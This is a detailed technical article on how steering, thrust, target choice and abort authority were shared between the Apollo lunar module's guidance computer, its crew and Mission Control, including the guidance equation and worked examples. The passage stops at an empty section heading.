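# How control was divided between the guidance computer and the crew in the Apollo lunar landings

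## The lunar module, its crew and its guidance computer

The Apollo lunar module was the American spacecraft that carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the Moon's surface and back. It landed six times between July 1969 and December 1972. Neil Armstrong commanded the first landing, on Apollo 11. Pete Conrad (Apollo 12), Alan Shepard (Apollo 14), David Scott (Apollo 15), John Young (Apollo 16) and Eugene Cernan (Apollo 17) commanded the others. Apollo 13 did not attempt its landing.

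On all six landings, a digital computer steered the craft and set its thrust for most of the descent, which took about 12 minutes, and the commander took over the steering near the end. People have described this arrangement in contradictory ways. *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (Eppler, 2019), a study for the designers of new lunar landers, lists some of them: the crew did all the flying, the crew did none of it, the ground flew the craft, the computer flew it. Most of these descriptions are partly true. The computer and the crew divided the work by function, and the division changed during the descent.

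### The craft and the cabin

The lunar module had two stages. The lower stage carried the legs, the landing radar and one large engine, and it stayed on the Moon as a launch platform when the crew left. The upper stage held the cabin and a smaller, fixed-thrust engine for the climb back to orbit.

The descent engine had a throttle, which was rare in a rocket engine. A soft landing depended on it because the craft grew lighter as it burned propellant, and near the ground its thrust had to match its weight closely. The engine could run anywhere from about 10 to about 65 per cent of its rated 10,500 pounds of thrust (46,700 newtons), or at a single full setting a little above 92 per cent. In between, the flows of fuel and oxidiser could change character independently of each other, which upset the mixture and wore away the nozzle, according to *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (Klumpp, 1971).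 Allan Klumpp designed the landing guidance equations and wrote this account while the flights were still going on.

The engine could swivel by up to 6 degrees, at a fifth of a degree per second. This was fast enough to keep the thrust in line with the centre of mass but too slow for quick turns. The craft used sixteen small thrusters for those, each producing 100 pounds (445 newtons) of thrust, in four clusters around the upper stage.

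Because the engine pushed along the craft's long axis, from the legs towards the roof, the craft had to lean to speed up or slow down across the ground. Tilting back directed part of the thrust against the forward motion, and tilting left made the craft drift left. Leaning also left less thrust to hold the craft up, so the throttle had to change with every change of tilt to keep the descent rate the same. Much of the sharing of control described below depends on this link between tilt and throttle.

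The crew flew standing, the commander at the left window and the lunar module pilot at the right. The commander's right hand held the attitude controller, a pistol grip that worked much like an aircraft's stick ("attitude" is the direction a craft points). A T-shaped handle by his left hand served as the throttle during the landing, and next to it was the rate-of-descent switch, a spring-loaded toggle. Each click made the computer hold a descent speed one foot per second (0.3 m/s) higher or lower. The lunar module pilot also had a stick and a throttle, but only the commander flew the landings.

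The commander's instruments included a ball that showed the craft's attitude, moving tapes for altitude and descent rate, and crossed pointers for forward and sideways speed. The two panes of his window were etched with scales called the landing point designator. When he lined up the scales and looked along the angle shown by the computer, he saw the spot where the craft was heading.

Despite the title, the lunar module pilot worked as a co-pilot. He watched the engine, the radar and the backup computer, usually worked the main computer's keyboard, and read numbers aloud so that the commander could keep looking out the window. Ragsdale (2018), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, a memo on guidance, navigation and control, gives the sample call "700, down 21, 43", which meant an altitude of 700 feet (213 m), a descent rate of 21 feet per second (6.4 m/s) and a sighting angle of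 43 degrees on the window.

### From the sensors to the engine

The guidance computer weighed 70 pounds (32 kg) and drew about 55 watts. It had 36,864 words of permanent memory for its programs and 2,048 words of memory that it could change. Each word was 16 bits, for a total of about 76 kilobytes. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designed the computer and wrote its landing software, called Luminary. Don Eyles, one of the programmers, writes in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that revision 99 flew on Apollo 11 and revision 116 on Apollo 12. The programs for the last part of the descent changed after those two flights.

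The display and keyboard sat between the two astronauts. It had three five-digit number displays, a window for the number of the running program, and two windows for two-digit codes called verbs and nouns. A verb stood for an action and a noun for the data it applied to. Verb 06 with noun 60, for instance, showed forward speed, descent rate and altitude in decimal. The display had no decimal points, so the crew had to remember that +00123 in the top row meant 12.3 feet per second (3.7 m/s), while +00145 in the bottom row meant 145 feet (44 m). The crew started the braking program by keying verb 37, ENTER, 63, ENTER. When the verb and noun flashed, the sequence that had produced the display waited for the crew to reply, often by pressing the PROCEED key.

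In the software Klumpp describes, the computer repeated most of its landing calculations every two seconds and ran the autopilot ten times a second.

The loop started with the inertial measurement unit, a sphere about a foot (30 cm) across. Inside it, gyroscopes kept a small platform fixed in orientation relative to the stars while the craft turned around it, and three accelerometers on the platform measured changes in velocity. In a step called navigation, the computer added these up and allowed for lunar gravity to estimate the craft's position and velocity. Errors in this estimate grew with time, and the accelerometers could not sense where the ground was, so from roughly 40,000 feet (12,200 m) down, the landing radar measured altitude with one beam and speed with three.

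Next, for guidance, the computer compared its estimate with a target and calculated the direction and amount of thrust it needed. It sent the direction to the digital autopilot, the software that fired the thrusters and swivelled the engine until the craft pointed the right way. It sent the amount to a throttle routine, which adjusted the engine's thrust in steps of about 2.7 pounds (12 newtons). The sensors then registered the craft's response, and the computer started the next pass.

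A second, smaller computer, the abort guidance system, was carried in case the first one failed. NASA meant it for getting the crew back to orbit, not for landing. It had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and keyboard, and it came from a different contractor to reduce the chance that both machines would have the same mistake. The *Apollo News Reference*, a press handbook from Grumman, which built the lunar module, gives its memory as 4,096 words. Ragsdale gives the same figure, but Eyles gives 6,144. The computer could start and stop the descent engine but could not throttle it, and it took no data from the landing radar.

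Mission Control in Houston received telemetry from the craft and tracking data from stations on Earth, and it could send new data to the guidance computer. The information it received was about one and a quarter seconds old, and any reply took equally long to reach the craft. According to Eppler, the cycle for an urgent abort could take as long as 20 seconds, including the time people needed to notice a problem, discuss it and tell the crew. So the controllers watched for slow drifts in the data, and the crew handled anything that needed an immediate response.

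### What "manual" meant

In the study, Eppler had to work out what a commander meant when he said he had taken the craft out of automatic and landed it manually. He could have been referring to any of several switches and programs, and with nearly all of them the computer was still at work.

The crew could set a mode switch in the cabin to automatic or attitude hold. In automatic, the autopilot pointed the craft in the direction set by guidance. In attitude hold, the commander used a stick to send the computer a request for a rate of rotation, in proportion to how far he pushed it. The autopilot then chose the thrusters and fired them until the craft was turning at that rate. When he let go, the autopilot stopped the rotation and held the craft's orientation. In both modes, commands went through the same software to the same thrusters.

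The stick could bypass the computer only when the commander pushed it all the way to its hard stop, a provision for emergencies. Switches inside the stick then closed a circuit straight to the thruster valves and overrode every other attitude command. Eppler concludes that no commander flew a landing this way.

*Lunar Module Pilot Control Considerations* (Hackler, Brickel and colleagues, 1968) describes an override that let the pilot use the stick even in the automatic position. The pilot could turn the craft about its thrust axis while guidance kept control of the other two axes. This changed the view from the window but not the direction of thrust.

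Thrust had its own switch, also with automatic and manual positions. In automatic, the engine received the sum of the computer's command and the throttle handle's. The handle supplied 10 per cent even at its lowest setting, so the computer reduced its own command by 10 per cent to compensate. The commander could therefore push the handle up to add thrust but could not use it to reduce thrust below the level set by the computer. The manual position cut off the computer's throttle commands, so only the handle controlled thrust.

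In most of what astronauts and engineers later called manual landing, the commander steered by giving the autopilot commands, and the computer kept controlling the engine.

### The phases of the descent

A short preparatory burn on the far side of the Moon lowered the orbit's low point to about 50,000 feet (15,200 m). The lunar module made this burn itself on Apollo 11 and 12. On later landings the command and service module, which stayed in orbit, made it instead, saving the lander's propellant.

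Powered descent began near that low point, with the craft moving at about 5,560 feet per second (1,700 m/s) some 250 nautical miles (460 km) short of the landing site. The engine ran at 10 per cent thrust for 26 seconds while it swivelled into line with the centre of mass, then went to full thrust. Program P63 controlled this braking phase. The craft flew engine first with its windows facing the sky, so the crew could not see the ground, except in the early minutes of Apollo 11's descent.

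At high gate, near 7,000 feet (2,100 m), the computer switched to P64, the approach phase. The craft pitched forward and the crew saw the landing area for the first time. Getting that view took extra propellant. Klumpp describes the braking trajectory as close to optimal and the approach as deliberately less efficient, so that the commander could see the site and move the target. Before the flights, engineers had considered starting the approach higher, and Hackler and colleagues put high gate at about 10,000 feet (3,000 m).

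If the crew did not intervene, P64 took the craft to about 100 feet (30 m) almost directly above the target, and a final-descent program then lowered it at a steady rate. Commanders usually intervened earlier, at around 500 feet (150 m). At about 5 feet (1.5 m), probes hanging below the footpads touched the ground and lit a blue light, the crew's cue to stop the engine.

Klumpp's typical figures for an undisturbed descent are 514 seconds of braking, 146 of approach and 31 for the rest, a total of about eleven and a half minutes. Eyles gives Apollo 11's times as 507 seconds of braking, 108 in the approach program and 140 in the final phase. Armstrong left the approach program early and then flew the final phase for more than four times Klumpp's 31 seconds.

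The table shows who controlled what in each program. It applies to the Apollo 11 and 12 software, with the cabin switches in the usual position for each program. Later versions of the software dropped P65 and P67.

| Program | Phase and typical altitude | Target | Attitude | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P63 | Braking, from 50,000 ft (15,200 m) to about 7,000 ft (2,100 m) | Computer, aiming for a site stored before launch | Computer | Computer |
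| P64 | Approach, from about 7,000 ft (2,100 m) down to 100 ft (30 m) if left to finish | Computer, aiming for a point that the commander can move | Computer | Computer |
| P65 | Automatic final descent, from about 100 ft (30 m) | No new choice: the craft comes down where P64 has brought it | Computer, which removes sideways and forward speed | Computer, which holds 3 ft/s (0.9 m/s) downward |
| P66 | Rate-of-descent mode, usually from about 500 ft (150 m) | Commander, by eye | Commander, through the autopilot | Computer, which holds the descent rate set by the commander |
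| P67 | Manual attitude and throttle; never used in a landing | Commander, by eye | Commander, through the autopilot | Commander |

The P67 row differs from Eppler's description of that program, in which the commander bypasses the computer entirely and fires the thrusters directly. NASA's checklist for the Apollo 12 crew makes that description doubtful. Its steps for reaching P67 are to push up the throttle handle and set the throttle switch to manual, and neither disconnects the autopilot from the stick.

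The program number did not always show who was steering. On Apollo 11, Armstrong took over the steering at 650 feet (200 m) by moving the mode switch to attitude hold, but the computer stayed in P64 until he used the rate-of-descent switch 12 seconds later, which started P66. The *Guidance System Operations Plan*, the specification for the Luminary software, lists a later change to permit attitude hold in P63, P64 and P65.

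### Six kinds of authority

Control of the lunar module involved six separate powers, and different holders could have them at the same time.

Planners chose the landing site before launch, and the computer stored its location in memory. From high gate onward, the commander could change the site, either by shifting the computer's target or by flying the craft somewhere else.

Steering controls which way the craft leans, and so how it moves across the ground. Thrust is how hard the engine pushes. P66 separated control of the two, and it split control of thrust between the commander, who chose a speed of descent, and the computer, which calculated the thrust that would produce it.

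On every flight, the crew was responsible for judging whether the ground ahead was fit to land on. The landing radar measured height and speed but could not detect boulders. Maps were little help either. Eppler notes that the best pre-landing pictures of the Apollo 16 site showed nothing smaller than about 20 metres (66 feet), several times the size of a rock that could wreck the craft.

The computer could detect some kinds of faults in itself and display a number. Someone in the cabin or in Houston then had to interpret the fault by deciding what the number meant and whether it mattered for the next few minutes of flight.

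The crew could abort the landing and return to orbit by pressing one of two buttons in the cabin. One kept the descent engine burning for the climb, and the other dropped the lower stage and lit the upper stage's engine. In either case, the guidance computer could then fly the return to orbit by itself. Written rules listed the failures that called for an abort, and the flight director in Houston could order one based on data the crew did not have. According to Eppler, the decision was entirely the commander's below high gate, when less than four minutes remained and Houston's information was always a little late.

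## How the computer flew the braking and approach phases

The braking program, P63, and the approach program, P64, used the same guidance equation and differed mainly in the targets they supplied to it. George Cherry of the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory derived the equation in 1964, and Klumpp simplified it for the lunar module's computer.

Every two seconds, the computer calculated the acceleration that would carry the craft from its estimated position and velocity to the target. Each calculation produced a new path rather than steering the craft back to one planned beforehand, and the craft flew about two seconds of that path before the next calculation replaced it. If the engine pushed a little too weakly or the autopilot pointed it slightly wrong, the next calculation started from the resulting position and velocity.

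### The guidance equation

Leaving out a small correction for delay, the commanded acceleration was

A = 12(Rₜ − R)/T² + 6(Vₜ + V)/T + Aₜ

where

- R and V are the craft's present position and velocity;
- Rₜ, Vₜ and Aₜ are the position, velocity and acceleration it should have at the target point;
- T is the time measured from the target point, so it is negative on the way there (T = −156 means 156 seconds to go);
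- A is the total acceleration the craft should have now.

All of these except T have an upward, a forward and a sideways component, measured from the landing site. The computer solved the equation for each direction with the same T, so that all three components would reach their target values at the same moment. It then subtracted lunar gravity from the resulting acceleration, because gravity already supplied that part. The engine had to push in the direction of the remainder, with a thrust equal to the remainder's size multiplied by the computer's estimate of the craft's mass.

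The 12 and the 6 come from an assumption about the shape of the path. Suppose that position, in each direction, is a quartic (fourth-power) function of time:

R = Rₜ + VₜT + AₜT²/2 + JT³/6 + ST⁴/24

Here J is the jerk at the target, meaning the rate at which acceleration changes, and S is the snap, the rate at which jerk changes. When T reaches zero, everything but Rₜ vanishes, so the path is bound to pass through the target position. It also has the right velocity and acceleration there, as differentiating once and twice shows. J and S are still unknown. Two facts are available to fix them: the path has to start at the craft's present position, and with its present velocity. Solving for the two unknowns gives

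J = 24(R − Rₜ)/T³ − 6(V + 3Vₜ)/T² − 6Aₜ/T

S = 72(Rₜ − R)/T⁴ + 24(V + 2Vₜ)/T³ + 12Aₜ/T²

The acceleration along the path is Aₜ + JT + ST²/2. Substituting for the jerk J and the snap S gives the guidance equation. For instance, the distance to the target has a factor of −24 from the jerk term and +36 from the snap term, which add to 12.

Klumpp later worked out a more general form of the Apollo equation, which lets engineers choose how strongly the computer steers back towards a reference path. In simulations, the general form removed deviations significantly faster. It came too late for Apollo 11, and the improvement did not justify reprogramming the later flights.

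### Finding the time to go

Nothing in this derivation fixes T. Klumpp (1966), in *A Manually Retargeted Automatic Descent and Landing System for LEM* (LEM was an earlier abbreviation for the lunar module), pointed out that a path of this kind can meet its end conditions in any length of time. The designers could therefore use T to satisfy one more condition, and they chose the forward component of jerk at the target. They stored a value for it with the other targets. Rearranging the formula for J then gives a cubic equation with T as the only unknown:

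JT³ + 6AₜT² + (18Vₜ + 6V)T + 24(Rₜ − R) = 0

The equation for the time to go uses only forward components. The computer solved it by Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeated small corrections. Its first guess was good because the time to go should have decreased by exactly the time since the last pass.

### A worked example from high gate

Klumpp's typical figures put the craft 7.5 km (24,600 feet) short of the site at high gate, moving forward at 129 m/s (423 feet per second), with about 156 seconds left to the approach target point. That point is only about 5 metres (16 feet) short of the site, so Rₜ can be taken as zero. Assume too that the craft should arrive with no forward velocity and no forward acceleration. The real targets were small but not exactly zero. With distances measured forward from the site, R is −7,500 metres, and

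A = 12 × 7,500/156² + 6 × 129/(−156) = 3.70 − 4.96 = −1.26 m/s²

The computer would therefore slow the craft at 1.26 m/s² (4.1 ft/s²). Braking evenly from 129 m/s to a stop in 156 seconds would take only 0.83 m/s², but the craft would cover 10 km and overshoot by about 2.5 km, so it has to brake harder at the start and ease off later.

The same calculation for height shows how far the craft leaned. At high gate it is 2,231 metres (7,320 feet) up and falling at 44 m/s (144 feet per second), and the target point is 29 metres (95 feet) up. For the craft to arrive there descending at 1 m/s (3.3 feet per second), again with no acceleration, the equation gives an acceleration of 0.65 m/s² upward. Countering lunar gravity takes another 1.62 m/s². The engine therefore has to supply about 2.27 m/s² upward and 1.26 m/s² backward, so the craft leans back about 29 degrees. Cheatham and Bennett, in *Apollo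 Lunar Module Landing Strategy*, a paper for NASA's *Lunar Landing Mission Symposium* (1966), show a lean of about 35 degrees after high gate on a somewhat different trajectory.

These numbers also show why the computer recalculated T. Substituting them into the cubic gives a jerk at the target of 0.0156 m/s³. If the commander moved the landing site 1,000 metres (3,280 feet) farther on and the stored jerk stayed the same, the time to go would increase from 156 to 168 seconds and the braking would fall from 1.26 to 0.99 m/s². If T had stayed at 156 seconds, the braking would have fallen to 0.77 m/s², almost twice the change. Klumpp had the computer adjust T because a fixed value would have made the response to a new site needlessly severe.

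### Targets the craft never reached

The guidance equation divides by T², so its commands would grow without limit as T approached zero. The planners avoided this by placing each target point beyond the end of its phase. The computer switched from P63 to P64 when 60 seconds remained to the braking target, and P64 ended when 10 seconds remained to the approach target.

The braking target was therefore below the lunar surface. Klumpp's typical figures put it 541 metres (1,775 feet) underground and 4.4 km (14,500 feet) short of the landing site. A craft that passed high gate at 2,231 metres, falling at 44 m/s, and kept braking in the same way for another minute would end up several hundred metres underground, but the craft followed this path only as far as high gate.

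The equation above leaves out a correction for the delay of about 2.2 seconds between the measurements and the craft's response. To allow for this delay, the computer commanded the acceleration the craft would need 2.2 seconds later. This correction also mattered most near the end of the phase. At high gate it barely changed the commanded acceleration, but with 10 seconds to go it cut the weight given to a position error to about a quarter of its uncorrected value, which kept the craft from reacting violently to small errors.

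### What planners settled on the ground

Engineers at MIT and at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston calculated the targets with a program on the ground and had them loaded into the onboard computer's memory shortly before launch.

For the approach, engineers worked out the whole path in advance. A quartic has five coefficients in each direction, and the planned path had no sideways motion, so ten conditions fixed it. According to Klumpp, the mission commander set some of these conditions. He specified the height and descent rate at the end of the phase, typically 30 metres (98 feet) and 1 m/s (3.3 feet per second). He also specified a point partway down, typically a descent rate of 5 m/s (16 feet per second) at 150 metres (490 feet) on a 16-degree slope. He chose this midpoint "according to his sense of safety" and to suit a possible switch to manual steering there. Other conditions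 made the end of the approach match the final-descent program, so that the craft would not pitch suddenly at the handover.

The engineers still had to decide when the craft should pass the start and the midpoint. They ran the calculation over a range of times and picked a case in which the attitude and thrust looked suitable. Their choice depended on an estimate of the craft's mass at high gate. If a later simulation showed that the estimate was too inaccurate, they had to pick another case.

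The braking phase was harder to plan because the engine ran at full thrust for most of it, whatever the equation commanded, so the real path was not a quartic. The engineers fixed seven of the ten conditions and found the other three by repeatedly simulating the descent and correcting the targets, which usually took three or four rounds.

The computer chose the exact moment of ignition. About ten minutes beforehand, P63 predicted where the craft would be when guidance began and ran the guidance equation on that prediction. It allowed for the 26 seconds at low thrust, found the attitude for ignition, and moved the ignition time if the craft was too high, too fast or off to one side. According to Klumpp, the attitude error on the first guidance pass was usually about a tenth of a degree, and the time the computer later spent controlling the throttle usually varied by about two seconds. The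 code survives in the Virtual AGC Project's reconstructed Apollo 11 listing, which is of revision 99's first release and differs from the release that flew only in the position of one label.

### The throttle gap and the moment of throttle-down

The designers first planned an engine that could throttle smoothly from 10 per cent to full thrust. The engine that flew had to avoid the range between about 65 and 93 per cent, where cavitation (vapour bubbles in the liquid) could start or stop in one propellant before the other and upset the mixture.

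The computer's throttle routine therefore sometimes had to override the guidance equation. If the equation commanded more thrust than the lower range could supply, the routine set the engine to maximum. It kept the engine there until the command fell below 57 per cent, and returned it to maximum only if the command later rose above 65 per cent. The gap between these two thresholds kept the engine from switching back and forth when the command hovered near the top of the lower range.

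Full thrust suited most of the braking phase anyway, because the faster the craft lost its orbital speed, the less propellant it burned holding itself up. But at full thrust the computer could only steer, and could not compensate for an engine that produced more or less thrust than expected. Cheatham and Bennett put the uncertainty in full thrust at about 1 per cent at the start, growing to 2 per cent after 300 seconds. Over a descent of 250 nautical miles (460 km), an average error of 2 per cent would move the end of braking by about 5 nautical miles (9 km).

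To give the computer time to correct the accumulated error, planners aimed the descent so that the engine came out of full thrust well before high gate. Cheatham and Bennett estimated that a margin of about 65 seconds would be enough and would require extra propellant equivalent to 45 feet per second (14 m/s). (Planners measure propellant by the change in speed it can produce.) The flights used a margin of about two minutes. Even so, Klumpp cites a calculation that propellant use in the braking phase, more than 6,600 kg (14,600 pounds), was within 16 kg (35 pounds) of the minimum possible for a descent with the same throttle margin.

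*Apollo Lunar Descent and Ascent Trajectories* (Bennett, 1970) describes the plan for Apollo 11. The thrust command would begin near 160 per cent of the engine's rating, far more than the engine could produce, and fall as the craft slowed. It would reach 57 per cent about two minutes before high gate, at a forward speed of 1,400 feet per second (427 m/s). The engine would then throttle down, and its actual thrust would match the command for the first time since the opening seconds of the burn.

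The timing of throttle-down was a test of both the engine and the guidance. A strong engine slowed the craft too quickly, so throttle-down came early and the craft used extra propellant during the longer period at reduced thrust. A weak engine delayed throttle-down, and if it had not come by high gate, the craft would miss its targets and might arrive on a path from which the crew could not see the site properly.

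Very low thrust could cause a worse problem. The time to go could run short while the craft was still moving far too fast. The thrust command would then climb instead of falling, beyond what the engine could produce, and the craft could end up on a path too dangerous to abort from. The flight controllers in Houston watched for this pattern on a plot of the thrust command against forward speed, and a mission rule called for an abort if it appeared. Two minutes of margin was enough even for an unusually weak engine with a faulty propellant valve.

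Bennett describes this from the controllers' point of view. The crew had a simpler check. If the thrust dropped close to the expected time, the engine had performed as expected and the guidance equation was converging on its target. On Apollo 11, the thrust was nearly normal and the command followed its plan. But this check compared the thrust with the computer's own estimate of the craft's position, so it could not show whether that estimate was right.

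### What the view cost

A descent planned only to save propellant would have come in low and flat. Cheatham and Bennett calculated that it would reach the landing area at an angle of about 9 degrees, with the craft still leaning far back. The crew could have looked up at the sky or, by rolling the craft over, down at the ground, but never ahead to where they were going.

The planners made the last part of the descent steeper and slower, with the craft more upright, so that the landing site appeared above the bottom edge of the window. The pilot could see down to 65 degrees below straight ahead. Cheatham and Bennett kept the site about 10 degrees above that limit, in case a correction for uneven ground made the craft pitch. Keeping the site higher in the window took a lot more propellant. The slope of the path had much less effect, and propellant use was about the same for any slope from 10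 to 20 degrees.

In the 1966 design, shaping the approach to give the crew a view of the landing site took about 270 feet per second (82 m/s) of extra velocity change. In Bennett's later propellant budget for Apollo 11, 85 feet per second of manoeuvring near the ground took 144 pounds (65 kg) of propellant. At that rate, shaping the approach used roughly 460 pounds (210 kg), enough to hover for about 50 seconds. The estimate is rough because the flights started the approach lower than the design's 9,000 feet (2,740 m). The shaping gave the crew about 45 more seconds between 9,000 feet and the start of the landing phase. The craft also flew much slower, moving forward at about 450 feet per second (137 m/s) at 5,000 feet (1,520 m) instead of 1,000 (305 m/s).

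Lighting was another reason to avoid a very shallow approach. The Sun stood low behind the craft, and shadows showed the shape of the ground. In a 1966 paper, Klumpp noted that a flatter path would make the shadows and fine detail harder to see, and he treated the angle as a compromise between visibility and fuel. On Apollo 11 the craft came down at about 16 degrees, while the Sun was expected to be between 10.9 and 13.6 degrees above the horizon, so the crew would look down at the site more steeply than the sunlight fell on it. Surface features would have tended to wash out if the crew had looked along the sunlight or from below it.

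The computer also improved the view by turning the craft about its thrust axis, which left the direction of thrust unchanged. During P64 it turned the craft to keep the landing site lined up with the scales on the commander's window. Close to the site this became impossible because the site was passing beneath the craft, so the computer gradually switched to pointing the craft straight ahead. In a typical automatic approach, the site stayed in view until about 5 seconds before the end of P64.

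### What the equations left out

The guidance equation had no term describing the ground at the target. If the stored position was in a field of boulders, the computer would calculate the same accelerations as for a smooth plain and bring the craft there just as accurately.

The equation also relied on estimated positions. Klumpp's 1966 paper defines its coordinates "as the computer knows them" and adds that sensor errors made the frame, which was supposed to be fixed to the Moon, turn slowly. Any error in R carried over into the command, so guidance would steer the craft towards the wrong point.

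Once the crew allowed the computer to use landing radar data, the radar could correct some of these errors, but it measured height above the ground directly beneath the craft. A rise in the terrain on the way to the landing site could therefore look like an error in the computer's altitude. Cheatham and Bennett simulated a bad case, in which uneven ground added to an initial altitude error of about 1,600 feet (490 m). The craft's pitch differed from the ideal by slightly more than 10 degrees before high gate as the guidance system responded to the height error.

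The radar could not measure the craft's position along its track. Its velocity beams could correct the speed but not an existing error in position. Apollo 11 began powered descent about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) along the track from where its computer placed it. No onboard sensor corrected the difference, and it remained until landing.

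## Decisions the computer left to the crew and Mission Control

The guidance computer could fly the lunar module from ignition to touchdown without anyone moving the stick, but the crew still had to use the keyboard. An astronaut had to press one key before the engine would light and other keys before the computer would use the landing radar's altitude readings. To correct an error in the craft's position along its track, the crew had to enter a number sent from Houston.

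Most of these decisions came up on a flashing display. According to Nevins (1970), in *Man-Machine Design for the Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control System*, the crew could reply by accepting the data shown, rejecting them or keying in new ones. This gave the crew complete control over the order of events, but some steps could not happen without them. They could ignore a few of the displays. The one at high gate, for instance, offered the commander the option of moving the landing point with his stick, and he did not have to reply if he was happy with the target.

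### Consent to ignition

Eyles's *LGC-Astronaut Interfaces During Landing*, a guide to Luminary 1D, the software version on Apollo 14, describes the last minutes before powered descent. If the guidance or throttle switches were in the wrong positions, the computer flashed a code. The crew could press PROCEED to have it check the switches again or ENTER to skip the check. On Apollo 11, a similar code wrongly indicated that the radar antenna was out of position. The crew cycled the switches and the code cleared.

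The display went blank 35 seconds before ignition and came back five seconds later, when the computer started using the accelerometers to update its position and velocity. Seven and a half seconds before ignition, the thrusters began pushing gently to settle the propellant in its tanks. At five seconds, verb 99 flashed on the display, and the engine would light only if someone pressed PROCEED. On Apollo 11, Buzz Aldrin, the lunar module pilot, pressed it.

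The engine stayed off unless the crew approved ignition. Late approval delayed ignition but not throttle-up, the change to full thrust at which guidance began, so a ten-second delay would have left the engine only 16 of its usual 26 seconds to swivel into line. Eyles also describes a case in which the computer could not finish predicting the orbit in time, so it raised an alarm and postponed both ignition and throttle-up. He advised giving up the landing unless the delay was small and the crew could throttle up by hand at the original time.

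The crew needed permission from Houston by radio before ignition. On Apollo 14, "You're Go for Fra Mauro" came about three and a half minutes before ignition, according to the annotated transcript in *Landing at Fra Mauro* (Jones, 1995). The software did not check for this permission, which reached the computer only through the astronaut's key press.

### LM-1 and the engine-failure display

Earlier software had once shut down a lunar module's descent engine without human approval. On 22 January 1968, NASA flew the first lunar module, LM-1, in Earth orbit with nobody aboard. Its descent engine was supposed to fire for about 38 seconds, but Eyles, who was listening in Cambridge, heard "Engine off" several seconds after "Engine on".

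A small piece of software called the delta-V monitor had shut the engine down. It waited a set time for the thrust to build up, then used the accelerometers to check that the engine was pushing. On LM-1, the thrust was still too low when the wait ended, so the software treated this as an engine failure.

The engine was working, but its fuel had arrived late. Engineers suspected that the valve between the fuel manifold and the engine leaked, and fuel entering the engine early could have caused an explosion. Shortly before the flight, they decided to keep fuel out of the manifold until ignition instead of letting it in several seconds earlier, so the fuel had farther to travel. The programmers could easily have lengthened the monitor's wait, but according to Eyles nobody told them about the change. Published accounts had blamed partly pressurised tanks, an explanation Eyles rejects after his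 own investigation. Controllers turned off the computer and achieved the flight's main objectives from the ground.

In Luminary 1D, the computer signaled a possible engine failure by flashing verb 97 and let the crew choose the response. It did this when the measured acceleration was too low, which in P63 meant a thrust below roughly 600 pounds (2,700 newtons). PROCEED reset the monitor and gave the engine more time to produce thrust, as LM-1's engine had needed. ENTER repeated the ignition sequence from five seconds before ignition. If the engine had failed partway through the descent, the crew were to abort using the upper stage's engine. If it was still running, an accelerometer might have failed.

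The monitor could not distinguish these cases because it checked the engine only through the accelerometers. The crew could compare its warning with the engine gauges, but at first they could not rely on feeling the thrust, since Armstrong did not notice it at 10 per cent.

### Accepting the landing radar

The landing radar's altitude could differ from the computer's because of bad navigation, uneven ground or a bad radar signal. The software checked whether the radar data were reasonable, and the crew and Houston then checked the data themselves before the computer could use them.

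Before letting the computer use the radar's altitude data, the crew and Mission Control checked DELTAH, the radar's altitude minus the computer's. Two lights on the computer's panel stayed on as long as the radar data were unusable. When the lights went out, the crew keyed verb 57, and DELTAH appeared on a flashing display. Pressing PROCEED let the computer start using the altitude data. If the crew did not press it, the computer continued with its own estimate. They could later stop the computer from using the data by keying verb 58.

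Bennett (1972), in *Apollo Experience Report*, explains why planners limited DELTAH, the difference between the radar's altitude reading and the computer's estimate. If the craft was higher than the computer estimated, guidance would steer down rapidly to reach its targets once the radar revealed the extra height. If the crew then had to abort, the craft could be falling too fast for the upper stage's engine to stop the fall before it hit the ground. Planners calculated the largest safe difference for each altitude at which radar data might first arrive. These limits were much wider than the expected navigation errors. If DELTAH exceeded them, the rule was to reject the radar data and abort.

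If the craft was lower than estimated, correcting the estimate did not cause a dangerous dive. The craft only had to stay within the separate abort limits on altitude and descent rate. On Apollo 11, DELTAH, the difference between the radar altitude and the computer's estimate, was about −2,900 feet (−880 m) according to Eyles and about −2,200 feet (−670 m) according to Bennett. Houston approved using the radar data while also ruling on the first program alarm, and Aldrin allowed the computer to use it at about 31,600 feet (9,600 m). When he looked again, the difference had shrunk to 900 feet (270 m).

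The difference shrank gradually because the computer corrected only a fraction of it at a time. Fjeld (2009), in *Masking the Abort Discrete*, gives the fraction as zero at 50,000 feet (15,200 m), rising to 35 per cent at 10,000 feet (3,050 m). For illustration, ten corrections at a constant 15 per cent would reduce an error of 2,900 feet to about 570 feet (174 m). At one correction every two seconds, this would take about 20 seconds, and the craft would not have to lurch towards a new path.

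### Moving the target by keyboard

Mission Control could measure a position error along the track, like the one on Apollo 11, from the craft's radio signal, but it needed a quick way to pass the correction to the computer. For Apollo 12, the programmers added noun 69, which let the crew shift the stored landing site by entering a distance in feet.

Moving the target made up for an error in the computer's estimate of the craft's position without correcting the estimate. The guidance equation uses position only to calculate the distance left to the target, Rₜ − R. If the computer's estimate was 4,200 feet too far along the track, moving the target 4,200 feet farther along corrected this distance. The estimate stayed wrong, and so did the latitude and longitude the computer displayed after landing.

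Bennett reports that Apollo 12's lunar module began powered descent about 5 nautical miles (9 km) north of the planned track and 4,200 feet (1,280 m) short of where the computer placed it. The navigation estimate included the sideways error, so guidance corrected it automatically, using propellant equivalent to a velocity change of about 10 feet per second (3 m/s). The estimate did not include the error along the track. Houston found that error, and the crew corrected for it by moving the landing site 4,200 feet downrange early in the braking phase. Throttle-down came about 5 seconds early, and the change used little extra propellant. Conrad could have made the same shift in the approach phase, but it would have taken more propellant. When the site came into view, he judged that guidance was within about 600 feet (180 m) of the target.

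The noun had separate entries for downrange distance, crossrange distance and altitude. Changing one took 14 keystrokes, and changing all three took 28. If the crew loaded it before selecting P63, the computer adjusted the ignition time to match. Later changes had to be moderate because the ignition time was already fixed. If nobody loaded the noun, its entries stayed at zero and the landing site did not move.

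When the landing target was changed on Apollo 14, Houston made the decision and the crew carried it out. Less than two minutes after ignition, Fred Haise, the astronaut speaking for Mission Control, radioed "plus 02800", a shift of 2,800 feet (850 m) downrange. Shepard typed in the number and, before entering it, asked Houston how it looked. The controllers could see his display by telemetry. Haise replied "go for Enter", and Shepard pressed the key about 35 seconds after the first call. This check could catch a typing mistake, but the crew had no comparable measurement for checking the correction itself.

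### Keeping an abort possible

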